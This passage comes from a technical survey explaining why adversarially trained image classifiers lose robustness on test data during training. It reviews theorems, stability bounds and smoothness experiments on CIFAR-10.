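when the attack may use any direction within the budget. The theorem gives the exact limits of the clean and robust error for every λ. The clean error, for instance, is the angle between the learned and the true weights, divided by π. The proof replaces an optimisation problem that contains a large random matrix with one that contains only a few unknown numbers. Donhauser and colleagues solved that smaller problem numerically and found that a positive penalty gave a lower robust error than the largest-margin classifier, so the comparison itself rests on numerical results.

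Wrong labels can't explain the loss of robustness. Unrestricted perturbations of 0.1 move about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, while perturbations at right angles to θ* move none, yet the two kinds of training led to similar robust errors. Donhauser and colleagues suggest instead that the classifier needs many small weights to give each training input a large margin, because in high dimensions the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. The attack's effect grows by ε for each unit of ‖θ‖₁, so spreading the weights out makes the attack stronger. With a stronger penalty, the classifier increases the average margin instead and keeps fewer, larger weights. Simulations support this explanation, but Donhauser and colleagues did not prove it.

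They even found that flipping some training labels could lower the robust error of a classifier trained without a penalty, because the largest-margin solution then no longer existed. A well-chosen penalty lowered the error more.

Neither theorem describes how robustness changes during training. In simulations of the classifier with d/n = 8, stopping gradient descent early gave a lower robust error than training to the end, but Donhauser and colleagues left a proof of this to future work. Clean error also rose in those simulations, whereas it fell slightly on CIFAR-10.

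### Why clean accuracy can stay high

Li and Li, whose work first appeared in 2023, ask why an adversarially trained network can classify new clean images well and still fail on new perturbed ones. They first compare how large a network has to be for each task. Suppose that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, and that a network of moderate size, f_clean, classifies clean images well but is not robust. The following classifier then has both properties:

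- within ε of a training image, it gives that image's label;
- everywhere else, it gives the same answer as f_clean.

This classifier resists every attack on the training images. New images hardly ever lie within ε of a training image, so the classifier is as accurate as f_clean on them, and as easy to attack. Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about N × D more parameters than f_clean, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of training images and D is the number of input values. The network uses the extra parameters to compute the input's distance to each training image and to output that image's label when the distance is below ε.

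Robustness on new images can require a far larger network. Li and Li also prove that for some data distributions satisfying the same assumptions, every network whose size is less than exponential in D has a substantial robust test error. The proof divides the input space into the regions where a ReLU network is linear, and limits how many different labellings the network can produce in them.

These results show that memorising can take far fewer parameters than becoming robust, but not that training favours the solution with fewer parameters. The exponential requirement applies only to the worst distributions, and photographs may be much easier. Even the N × D estimate is too high for CIFAR-10, where it comes to about 154 million parameters. In Li and Li's experiment, a Wide ResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million, reached 99.57% robust accuracy on the training images. Narrower versions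 memorised less, and one with a tenth of the width reached 64.19%.

### How a network can learn a signal and then memorise noise

Li and Li's second result is about how the network changes during training. Each input is divided into patches, one of which contains the signal αyw, where y is the class (+1 or −1), w is a fixed direction of length 1 and α is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain random noise at right angles to w. The network has two layers, and its score is a sum of the q-th powers of the inner products between each filter and each patch, where q is at least 3. The attack can change only the signal patch, and only along w. The loss combines clean and perturbed inputs.

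They prove that training goes through three phases.

1. The filters align with w until the network classifies clean inputs correctly.
2. This alignment almost stops, because the attack removes most of the signal. If it removes 90% and q is 3, the signal's contribution to the score falls to a thousandth of its clean value.
3. The loss on perturbed inputs is still high, so the filters align with the noise in individual training inputs until the network has memorised them.

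At the end of training, the clean test error and the robust training error are close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about one half. The noise patches identify the training inputs but don't help classify new ones.

This is a precise mechanism for memorisation, and it explains why clean accuracy survives. However, it relies on an extreme attack that leaves only about 1/√d of the signal, where d is the number of values in a patch. In Li and Li's simulation, the attack was as large as the signal (both were 10), so it could erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have done better than chance on new perturbed inputs. The simulated network scored 100% on perturbed training inputs and 17.5% on perturbed test inputs.

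The theorem also does not prove that the network is ever robust on new inputs. Fu and Wang (2023) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that the theorem therefore explains why a network fails to become robust, but not why it loses robustness it already had.

### Very wide networks: does the effect of the attack fade?

Fu and Wang tried to fill that gap with the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. For a network with one output f, the kernel is

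K(x, x′) = ∂_θ f(x) · ∂_θ f(x′)

the dot product of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In an ordinary network, K changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it stays fixed, and the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. With the squared loss ½(f − y)², its output after ordinary training for a time t is

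f_t(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−K(X, X) t)) (f₀(X) − Y)

Here X and Y are the training inputs and their labels, f₀ is the untrained network and I is the identity matrix. The exponential determines how much of the original training error is left at time t.

Fu and Wang add an attack and simplify it in two ways. First, they replace the perturbation budget ε with a learning rate η, so the attack follows the gradient of the loss for a fixed time S with no limit on distance. Second, they hold the derivatives of the output with respect to the input fixed at their initial values.

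1. It moves the image at the rate η(f − y)∇ₓf.
2. This changes the output at the rate η‖∇ₓf‖²(f − y).
3. Since ∇ₓf is frozen, the error f − y has grown by a factor of exp(ηS‖∇ₓf‖²) when the attack ends.
4. The training step is proportional to this error, so the network fits the image faster by the same factor.

The quantity ‖∇ₓf‖² comes from a second kernel, A(x, x′) = ∂ₓf(x) · ∂ₓf(x′), which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularisation kernel. It has the same form as K, but its derivatives are with respect to the input. Adversarial training has the same solution as ordinary training, except that a diagonal matrix Ξ(t) replaces the time t. Its entry for image i is

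Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(A(xᵢ, xᵢ) ηᵢ(τ) S) dτ

In effect, training time runs at its own rate for each image, and the rate is higher if the untrained network's output is more sensitive to changes in that image. Suppose two images do not influence each other, K is 1 for both, and their rates are 1 and 3. At t = 1, the network still has 37% of its original error on the first image and 5% on the second. At t = 10, less than 0.01% is left on either, so the difference in rates no longer matters.

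The general result has the same form. If the perturbations are small enough and every clock keeps running, the exponential goes to zero and the network ends up at

f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

which is also where ordinary training ends. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping would then help because it ends training while Ξ(t) still has an effect.

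Even the last checkpoint of a real adversarially trained network is far more robust than an ordinary network, so real networks do not end up where ordinary training would take them. They probably differ from the proved result because the proof uses a simplified attack. In step 1, that attack moves the image by an amount proportional to f − y, so it stops changing the image once the network's output matches the label. Real PGD starts from a random perturbation and can use its whole budget however well the network fits the clean image.

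The theorem also does not address robust accuracy. It describes the prediction at each time and shows that the effect of the attack disappears in the end, but it does not prove that the network was robust before that. The order of the limits also matters, because the proof that a wide network follows these equations covers any fixed training time as the width grows, whereas degeneration requires unlimited time.

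### Testing the idea with Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang tested whether a better choice of Ξ can make an infinitely wide network robust. Their method, Adv-NTK, builds the network's predictions from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacks 2,000 other images with PGD, and adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ to lower the squared loss on the attacked images. The table compares Adv-NTK with an infinitely wide network without adversarial training and with finite networks at the end of PGD training. All figures are robust test accuracies in percent, and the number after each network type is its depth.

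| Network | Budget | PGD training, finite width | Infinite width, ordinary | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 | 8/255 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| Fully connected, 5 | 8/255 | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| Fully connected, 10 | 8/255 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| Convolutional, 3 | 8/255 | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| Convolutional, 10 | 8/255 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |
| Fully connected, 10 | 4/255 | 10.00 | 24.43 | 30.91 |

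Adv-NTK was more robust than the ordinary infinitely wide network in every row. Its advantage over PGD training is less meaningful, because the deepest finite networks failed to train, reaching only 10.00% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Fu and Wang also report that Adv-NTK did not beat the best checkpoint of PGD training, and suggest that finite networks gain additional robustness from being non-linear.

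The experiment confirms that Ξ can influence robustness, but it does not test whether PGD training loses robustness because the effect of Ξ fades. Adv-NTK sets Ξ directly and does not follow the predicted path over time.

### Fitting noisy labels in ordinary training

Hou and colleagues use the same kernel for ordinary training and prove limits on the error under attack both early and late. The labels are the true function plus random noise. With early stopping at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), a very wide network reaches the smallest error that any method can guarantee, up to constants. After time n^(6/d+1), its error under attack is at least

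Dσ² log(n rᵈ)

for some constant D, where σ is the size of the label noise. This lower limit grows with n if the number of training points within reach of an attack, roughly n rᵈ, also grows.

The idea behind the late bound is that the network by then fits each noisy label almost exactly, so its output has a spike at each training point. An attacker can move a test point to the worst spike within reach. The largest of k normally distributed errors is typically about σ√(2 log k), and squaring it gives the logarithm in the bound.

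For five inputs, 100 training points and s = 3, early stopping would come at about t = 12 and the late bound would apply from about t = 25,000. The theorem does not cover the times in between. In simulations and on a medical dataset with ten variables, the error under attack fell and then rose, as expected.

Hou and colleagues also analyse a kernel with a narrow spike added to it. When the kernel's predictor fits the training data exactly, including the noise, its clean error still approaches zero as n grows, but its error under attack grows without limit.

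These are the clearest proofs that robustness gets worse with time, but the mechanism cannot apply directly to photographs. With n = 50,000 images, d = 3,072 input values and an ℓ2 budget r of about 0.5, n rᵈ is around 10⁻⁹²⁰, so an attack cannot move a test image to a training image. The theorem also covers only ordinary training on noisy labels. Adversarial training would flatten narrow spikes because it makes the network fit the whole neighbourhood of each training point.

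### How much one training example can matter

Another approach bounds the gap between training and test loss by measuring how much the result depends on any one training example. A training method is uniformly stable if replacing one example in any training set changes the trained network's expected loss on any input by at most a fixed amount. The expected gap between test and training loss is then at most that amount.

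Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, proved that for a convex loss this gap is at most

(2LCε + 2L²/n) · Σₜ αₜ

where αₜ is the learning rate at step t, L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and C limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. Ordinary training has the same bound without the first term.

The proof follows the distance between the weights in the two runs. When both runs use the same example, a step on a smooth convex loss cannot move the weights further apart. But the worst-case loss is not smooth. Its gradient can jump by up to 2Cε, so each step can increase the distance by up to 2Cεαₜ. The runs use different examples only once in n steps on average, which gives the 1/n term.

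In an earlier analysis from 2021, Xing and colleagues used a bound for any non-smooth loss, which is proportional to α√T + αT/n for T steps of size α. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound does not depend on the budget ε, so it is the same for a tiny budget as for 16/255. Their own bound approaches the one for ordinary training as ε shrinks, which is consistent with the absence of robust overfitting at small budgets.

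Their bound also has the right shape over time. If D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, the difference between the final test loss and the lowest possible one is at most

(2LCε + 2L²/n) · αT + D²/(αT) + L²α

As training continues, the middle term falls and the first term rises, so the upper limit on the loss is lowest at an intermediate time. But the actual loss can stay below this limit without ever rising. Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower limit that grows with ε√T, but it applies to the distance between the weights in two runs, not to a network's robust accuracy.

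Two measurements fit the bound badly. First, enough generated images eliminated the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the bound's ε term does not shrink as n grows. Second, the measured fall begins just after the first learning-rate cut, when the bound starts to grow ten times more slowly. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, and in the usual schedule about 95% of that sum comes before that cut at epoch 100.

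*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) explores the idea that this lack of smoothness contributes to robust overfitting. The adversarial loss is neither smooth nor convex, but under common assumptions it is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared weights makes it convex. The paper uses weak convexity to look for uniformly stable training methods. If such a method prevented the fall in robust test accuracy without reducing robust training accuracy, that would be better evidence for the idea than the bounds are.

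### When overfitting does no harm

The 2026 vision transformer theorem by Zhang and colleagues is one of several results on benign overfitting, in which fitting the training data closely does not hurt performance on new inputs. Earlier proofs covered adversarial training of linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and this one covers a simplified transformer with one attention layer.

Their data also consists of patches. One patch is a signal, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class, and the rest are noise. The two signals are at right angles and have equal length ‖μ‖. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the size of the noise and d is the number of values in a patch. The theorem has two cases, depending on the size of the budget τ, which applies to each patch.

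- If τ is small compared with ‖μ‖, attention learns to pick out the signal. Benign overfitting requires N·SNR² to be above a constant, where N is the number of training examples.
- If τ is a moderate fraction of ‖μ‖, the attack prevents attention from learning, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It then needs a larger N·SNR² and more training steps.

In both cases the robust training loss approaches zero, and the robust test error is at most

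exp(−c · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant c. The proof shows that the weights align with the signal faster than with the noise, so memorising the noise changes few predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no classifier can have a robust error below 25% once τ reaches ‖μ‖, and describe their range of budgets as almost tight. But their error bound can hold only for budgets below about 0.71‖μ‖. The two signals are √2‖μ‖ apart, so an attack with that budget can move both to the midpoint between them, where no classifier can distinguish the classes.

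In the simulations, which used at most 22 training examples and a perturbation budget of 5% of the signal's length, networks became robust roughly where N·SNR² passed a fixed value. The pattern also appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with noise added to the images.

Li and Li reach the opposite result with similar data because their attack removes nearly all of the signal. Together, the two theorems suggest that memorising noise is harmless as long as enough of the signal remains after the attack. Similarly, robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 appears only at larger perturbation budgets.

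### Robust networks exist, but does training find them?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that infinitely many networks can fit the perturbed training data perfectly and still be robust on new data. The result holds if the classes are at least 2ε apart, the training inputs are far enough from one another, and the true probability of each class is smooth and never too close to 50%.

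The proof starts with a network that approximates the best possible classifier and changes its output only near the training points. If a training label is wrong, the changed region has to cover every perturbation of that input, which is a cube with sides of 2ε. A clean test point causes an extra error only if it lies in such a cube. An attack can reach the cube from up to ε away, so the region that matters under attack has sides of 4ε. The extra errors are therefore at most proportional to

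- n(2ε)ᵈ on clean inputs;
- n(4ε)ᵈ under attack.

For two inputs, 100 training points and ε = 0.01, these are 0.04 and 0.16. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower limit under attack that grows at the same rate, which makes some robust generalisation gap unavoidable for networks that fit wrong labels. That lower limit is zero when the best classifier makes no mistakes, so the gap in this theorem comes entirely from label noise.

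For CIFAR-10, (4ε)ᵈ is below 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰, so the unavoidable gap would be negligible unless the constants in the bound are enormous. They may be enormous, because photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs.

The networks in the proof can also be enormous. Their size is roughly ζ^(−d/α) + n, where ζ is how far the class probability stays from 50% and α is its smoothness. With ζ = 0.4, α = 10 and d = 3,072, the number of input values in CIFAR-10, the first term exceeds 10¹²⁰. This term is moderate only if the probability is extremely smooth. Because the theorem assumes smoothness, it does not contradict Li and Li's exponential lower bound, which covers worst-case separated data and does not assume smoothness.

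Shi and colleagues prove only that such networks exist and do not show how an optimiser could find them. If they also exist for photographs, robust overfitting happens because training fails to choose them from among the networks that fit the data.

### Which theorems predict a fall over time?

The table compares the theorems on three features of robust overfitting: the model is trained adversarially, its robustness first rises and then falls, and its clean accuracy does not fall. A complete explanation would need to include all three.

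| Theorem | Adversarial training? | Robustness over time | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donhauser and colleagues, regression | No | Falls as the penalty shrinks, which resembles longer training | Improves |
| Donhauser and colleagues, classification | Yes | Fall over time simulated, not proved | Gets worse |
| Li and Li | Yes, limited to the signal | Low at the end, no earlier peak proved | High |
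| Fu and Wang | Yes, without a fixed budget | Effect of the attack fades, accuracy not covered | Not covered |
| Hou and colleagues | No | Good with early stopping, worse later | Can stay good |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes, convex loss | Upper limit on the loss falls, then rises | Not covered |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | High at the end under the stated conditions | High |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Only the existence of robust networks | High |

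No theorem in the table has all three features. Li and Li's model may be the easiest to extend. Some inputs could contain a signal strong enough to survive the attack, and others only a weak one. The network should then become robust by learning the strong signal, and later memorise the noise in the inputs that lack it. If this memorisation also worsened its answers on new inputs with the strong signal, the model would reproduce the fall in robustness. It would also closely match the distillation experiments, where the harm came from training images the network could not learn robustly.

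## Does the learned function become less smooth in its input?

In *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, Li and Spratling (2022) measured how the loss around real photographs changes while robust accuracy falls, which none of these theorems describes. At each checkpoint, they kept the weights fixed and measured how steeply the loss rises when the pixels change and how quickly that slope changes. They conclude that robustness on new images declines because the loss around those images becomes steeper and more curved.

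### How slope and curvature can conflict

The earlier approximation of the loss near an image adds a slope term and a curvature term to the clean loss. Pixel by pixel, with gᵢ for the slope in pixel value i and Hᵢⱼ for the second derivatives, it is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

An attack cannot change the clean loss L(x), so it has to raise the other two terms. If each of their parts could be positive at once, with every pixel value changed by the full budget ε, the attack would gain

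ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| + (ε²/2) Σᵢⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|

Usually it gains less. The same δᵢ appears in several parts, and a sign that makes one of them positive can make another negative.

Suppose two pixels have slopes +1 and −1, with a cross-curvature H₁₂ = H₂₁ = 4 and no other curvature, and the budget is 0.5. The gain is then δ₁ − δ₂ + 4δ₁δ₂.

| Perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) | Slope term | Curvature term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
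| (0.5, −0.5), following the signs of the slopes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the best possible | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit if nothing conflicted | 1 | 1 | 2 |

FGSM follows the signs of the slopes, so here it gains nothing. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. From a random start and with small steps, it nearly always ends at (0.5, 0.5) or (−0.5, −0.5), and it gains 1 at either point. Curvature therefore weakens a one-step attack much more than a multi-step one.

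### Adversarial training as a penalty on slope

Adversarial training minimizes the clean loss plus the increase caused by the perturbation, so it acts like ordinary training with an added penalty on the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the input. When the perturbation is ε times the sign of the input gradient g, the slope part of the penalty is ε‖g‖₁, the perturbation budget times the gradient's L1 norm.

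The penalty acts on each slope according to the direction in which the attack moved that pixel. With a learning rate of η, a weight update that lowers gᵢδᵢ changes the slope gᵢ by about

−η δᵢ ‖∂gᵢ/∂θ‖²

The slope falls if δᵢ is positive and rises if δᵢ is negative. It therefore gets closer to zero if the attack moved the pixel uphill, and steeper if the attack moved the pixel downhill to gain from something else.

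In the two-pixel example, training on the FGSM perturbation flattens both slopes. But because δ₁δ₂ is negative, it also raises the cross-curvature, which makes the next FGSM attack even weaker. Training on the best perturbation lowers the curvature but makes the second slope steeper.

The penalty can only be as strong as the attack. Li and Spratling measure the effectiveness of a training attack as

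E[ (L(x + δ) − L(x)) / (L(x + δ*) − L(x)) ]

where δ is the training attack's perturbation and δ* comes from 50 steps of PGD. A value of 1 means that the training attack raises the loss as much as the longer attack does. In the example, with the best perturbation as δ*, the effectiveness of FGSM is 0. On training images, 50 steps were enough for the loss to level off. On validation images the loss kept rising up to 200 steps, so they computed effectiveness on training images only.

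### Slope and curvature during training

Li and Spratling trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the usual learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. They measured slope by the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. They measured curvature by the Hessian spectrum, which is the sum of the magnitudes of the 20 largest eigenvalues of H, averaged over 2,000 images.

After the first learning-rate cut, the gradient norms on training and validation images diverged. The norm on training images dropped late in the run, so the loss was steeper around validation images than around training images. Attacks also raised the loss more on validation images, and this difference grew throughout training. The Hessian spectrum rose as well, and the training attack became steadily less effective. Others had seen curvature rise during catastrophic overfitting, but Li and Spratling believe they were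 the first to see it without such a collapse.

This rise occurs within a single adversarial run and is small compared with the difference between robust and ordinary networks. It is therefore compatible with the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, because they compared robust networks with ordinary ones. In a later experiment by Li and Spratling with a PreActResNet-18, an ordinary network ended with a gradient norm of 276 and a Hessian spectrum of 17.22 on test images. For a PGD-trained network that had already overfitted, the values were 30.9 and 0.117, about a ninth and a 150th as large. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) likewise found over a thousandfold less normalised curvature in robust networks than in ordinary ones.

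The gap in slope between training and validation images may reflect the network's confidence more than the function's shape, since the loss gradient shrinks as the network assigns the correct class a higher probability. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their scores is equally steep around a training image and a validation image. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 95% on the training image and 40% on the validation image, the loss gradient is 12 times as large on the validation image. Memorising the training images would produce this gap even if the scores became no steeper anywhere.

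Curvature is also hard to measure in a ReLU network. The network's scores are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the Hessian of the loss contains only the curvature from converting scores into a loss. Li and Spratling therefore made two checks on the training images. They replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation, and measured the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. Both checks showed the same trend as the Hessian spectrum. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients, so confidence alone is unlikely to explain the rise in curvature.

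### Does a weaker attack make the loss more curved?

According to Li and Spratling, curvature makes the training attack less effective, which weakens the penalty and lets the curvature grow further.

They tested each direction separately. To see whether weak attacks raise curvature, they computed strong perturbations with 20 steps of PGD, then weakened them by either shrinking them or flipping the signs of up to half the pixel changes. They trained an already robust network on the resulting images for one epoch. The less effective the perturbations were, the higher the network's curvature was afterwards.

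To see whether curvature weakens attacks, they attacked those networks and also some checkpoints whose weights they had perturbed with random noise. Both FGSM and ten-step PGD became less effective as curvature rose, and FGSM did so faster, as the two-pixel example would suggest.

These experiments support both links, but they don't show that the fading penalty causes robust test accuracy to fall. A weaker training attack should make the network less robust on its training images too, yet robust training accuracy keeps rising. In Wang and colleagues' long training run, it rises even under an attack with twice the budget used in training. The training attack may become less effective relative to 50 steps of PGD and still be strong enough to keep the training images robust. In that case, the fading penalty would not explain why robust accuracy falls on test images but not on training images.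 Fu and Wang's theory of very wide networks has a similar gap, since the matrix that carries the effect of the attack also fades in that theory.

### Is the clean loss to blame?

Li and Spratling attribute the difference between training and test images mainly to the clean loss. Their first argument is that ordinary training has the same problem, since an attack there also raises the loss on test images increasingly more than on training images. But an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy on either set, so its robust accuracy can hardly fall. The argument therefore stretches the term "robust overfitting" to cover any growing gap in loss.

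Their second argument comes from an intervention. They took one-step FGSM training from a random start and subtracted part of the clean loss:

L(x + δ) − αL(x)

The expansion shows that this is approximately (1 − α)L(x) plus the penalty, so a larger α puts less weight on the clean loss. The gap between training and test adversarial loss shrank as α rose from 0 towards 1.

However, a large α also rewards a network for being wrong on clean images. Suppose one network has a clean loss of 0.2 and an adversarial loss of 1.0, and another has losses of 1.0 and 1.5. The first is better on both, but with α = 0.8 the objective is 0.84 for the first and 0.70 for the second, so minimizing it favors the second. At α = 1, a network that gives the same output for every image reaches an objective of zero. The gap could have shrunk because the network fitted everything less well, and a smaller gap in loss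 does not mean higher robust accuracy.

The same concern applies to a companion experiment that added a penalty on the squared gradient norm to ordinary training. The gap in adversarial loss shrank as the penalty grew.

One earlier result does fit Li and Spratling's view. When Yu, Shi and colleagues kept training on small-loss photographs without perturbing them, robust test accuracy fell severely. But this may only be the effect of returning to ordinary training. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they cannot explain why minimising the clean loss makes the slopes on seen and unseen images diverge.

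### Does smoothing the loss prevent the fall?

If a rough loss causes the fall in robust test accuracy, a regulariser that smooths the loss should prevent it. Li and Spratling proposed Adversarial Logits Consistency (AdvLC), which penalises differences between the model's scores for a clean image and for its perturbed copy.

1. Attack the images as usual.
2. For every image and every class, compute the absolute difference between the score on the clean image and the score on the perturbed one.
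3. Keep the 100 largest differences. A batch of 100 images with ten classes has 1,000.
4. Add up these differences, multiply the sum by a constant and add the result to the adversarial loss.

In one-step training, penalising only the largest differences gave the best checkpoint about one point higher robust accuracy than penalising all of them, with similar clean accuracy. AdvLC reuses the perturbation from training and needs no second derivatives, so it added only about 3% to the time per batch.

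They compared it with other smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18 and ten-step PGD training. CURE, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises the change in the loss gradient between an image and a perturbed copy. GradAlign penalises only the change in the gradient's direction. LogitAlign and Consistency compare the network's outputs on two perturbed images, one made from the original and the other from a noisy or augmented copy. "Two-teacher distillation" is the combination of soft labels by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Robust accuracies are percentages under AutoAttack, and the last two columns are measurements on test images at the end of training.

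| Added to PGD training | Best | Last | Fall in points | Gradient norm | Hessian spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.50 | 40.42 | 6.08 | 30.9 | 0.117 |
| Penalty on gradient norm | 46.45 | 41.90 | 4.55 | 21.2 | 0.051 |
| CURE | 46.24 | 42.38 | 3.86 | 17.9 | 0.020 |
| GradAlign | 45.01 | 38.96 | 6.05 | 28.3 | 0.063 |
| LogitAlign | 46.59 | 43.42 | 3.17 | 22.0 | 0.038 |
| Consistency | 48.11 | 47.66 | 0.45 | 14.8 | 0.026 |
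| Two-teacher distillation | 47.92 | 46.15 | 1.77 | 19.4 | 0.050 |
| The same with weight averaging | 49.58 | 49.26 | 0.32 | 16.8 | 0.042 |
| AdvLC | 48.73 | 45.11 | 3.62 | 18.0 | 0.033 |
| AdvLC with weight averaging | 50.55 | 49.73 | 0.82 | 13.9 | 0.018 |

AdvLC with weight averaging gave the most robust network at both checkpoints. Without averaging, AdvLC raised the best robust accuracy by 2.2 points but removed only about 40% of the fall in robust accuracy. It also lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 83.40% to 81.16%. The gain was larger with one-step training, where AdvLC raised the best robust accuracy from 41.77% to 47.07%, slightly above that of plain ten-step PGD training.

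Every method in the table lowered the gradient norm and the curvature, and nearly all of them reduced the fall. But low curvature was not enough. CURE had less curvature than Consistency but lost 3.86 points, compared with 0.45 for Consistency. Two-teacher distillation with averaging had twice as much curvature as CURE and lost only 0.32. Among the 45 pairs that the ten networks form, the network with the larger gradient norm had the larger fall in 36, and the one with the larger Hessian spectrum did in 32, where chance would give about 22. Confidence may again explain why the gradient norm matches the fall better, because an overfitted network is confidently wrong on many test images.

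Directly penalizing the gradient norm was among the least effective methods, and in one-step training it slightly increased the fall. Li and Spratling point out that the norm on training images drops late in training even without a penalty. By the time the network overfits, the norm on training images is already small, so the penalty can reduce it little further. The penalty has no direct effect on the test images, where the loss is steep.

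### Activation functions with low curvature

Changing the activation function limits curvature without adding a penalty to the loss. In a two-layer network with score w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For given weights, a smaller σ″ means less curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, combine this with a bound by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. If the score has to change by c to alter the answer, and has slope g and largest curvature ν at the image, then the smallest perturbation that succeeds has a length of at least

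(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

as long as the second-order approximation holds. With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12.

The bound applies to one image at a time and does not explain why training and test images should differ. To investigate that difference, Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five activation functions and tested them with 20-step PGD with five restarts. The second column of the table follows from each function's formula. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

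| Activation | Largest σ″ | Final robust training accuracy | Early-stopped test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.00 | 92.27% | 50.31% | 47.21% | 3.10 |
| ReLU | – | 82.46% | 51.06% | 49.25% | 1.81 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 50.15% | 49.31% | 0.84 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.62% | 49.18% | 0.44 |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15% | 49.41% | 48.91% | 0.50 |

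With SiLU, the robust generalisation gap was 7 points, compared with 33 for ReLU. Almost all of the difference comes from the training images, which the SiLU network fits much less closely. On test images, SiLU was slightly less robust than ReLU at both checkpoints. The ReLU network lost only 1.81 points, far less than in most other experiments, so there was little loss for SiLU to prevent.

SiLU helped more on CIFAR-100, where it raised final robust accuracy from 18.81% to 24.29%, but a ReLU network with early stopping reached 25.91%.

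Singla and colleagues also varied curvature within a single family of functions, x · sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the gap grew from 1.76 to 38.57 points, but final robust test accuracy also rose at every step, from 45.24% to 50.63%. Strict smoothness made no difference, since LeakyReLU, which has a kink at zero, showed the same pattern when they varied the slope on its negative side. The gap ranged from 4 to 38 points, while final robust test accuracy stayed between 48.16% and 49.62%.

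An activation function with low curvature does not always keep a network from fitting its training images. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, a SiLU network fitted its training images more closely than the ReLU network did and still overfitted. The training set-ups differed, but this result suggests SiLU helps only when it makes the training images harder to fit.

### Do smoother networks have smaller gaps?

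In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues looked for such relationships in 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the network design, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping. For each network, they compared the robust generalisation gap with measurements on the training images.

Networks with a larger loss gradient tended to have a smaller gap. Kendall's rank correlation was −0.42, so in roughly 71% of pairs the network with the larger gradient had the smaller gap. The correlation was still −0.35 among networks with similar adversarial training loss. Two other measures of how much the output changes within the budget also correlated negatively with the gap (−0.23 and −0.45).

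This is the opposite of what one would expect if a steep loss caused the gap, but it agrees with the late drop in gradient norm that Li and Spratling saw on training images. A network that has memorised its training images is very confident about them, so its loss there is flat, and smoothness around those images is a poor sign of smoothness elsewhere. Some networks in the collection also had a small gap because they were not robust on either set. Kim and colleagues warn against treating any of these measures as proof that one network is better than another.

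### The law of robustness

A separate line of theory concerns how smooth a function can be if it fits its training data. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves, so L limits its slope everywhere. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a general form of the law of robustness, which covers noisy labels. Under this law, for certain kinds of data, a network can fit n examples, each with d input values, to below the noise level and keep L small only if it has at least on the order of nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is several times as many parameters as a Wide ResNet-28-10 has. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers. With too few parameters, a classifier that fits its data must have either steep scores or low confidence.

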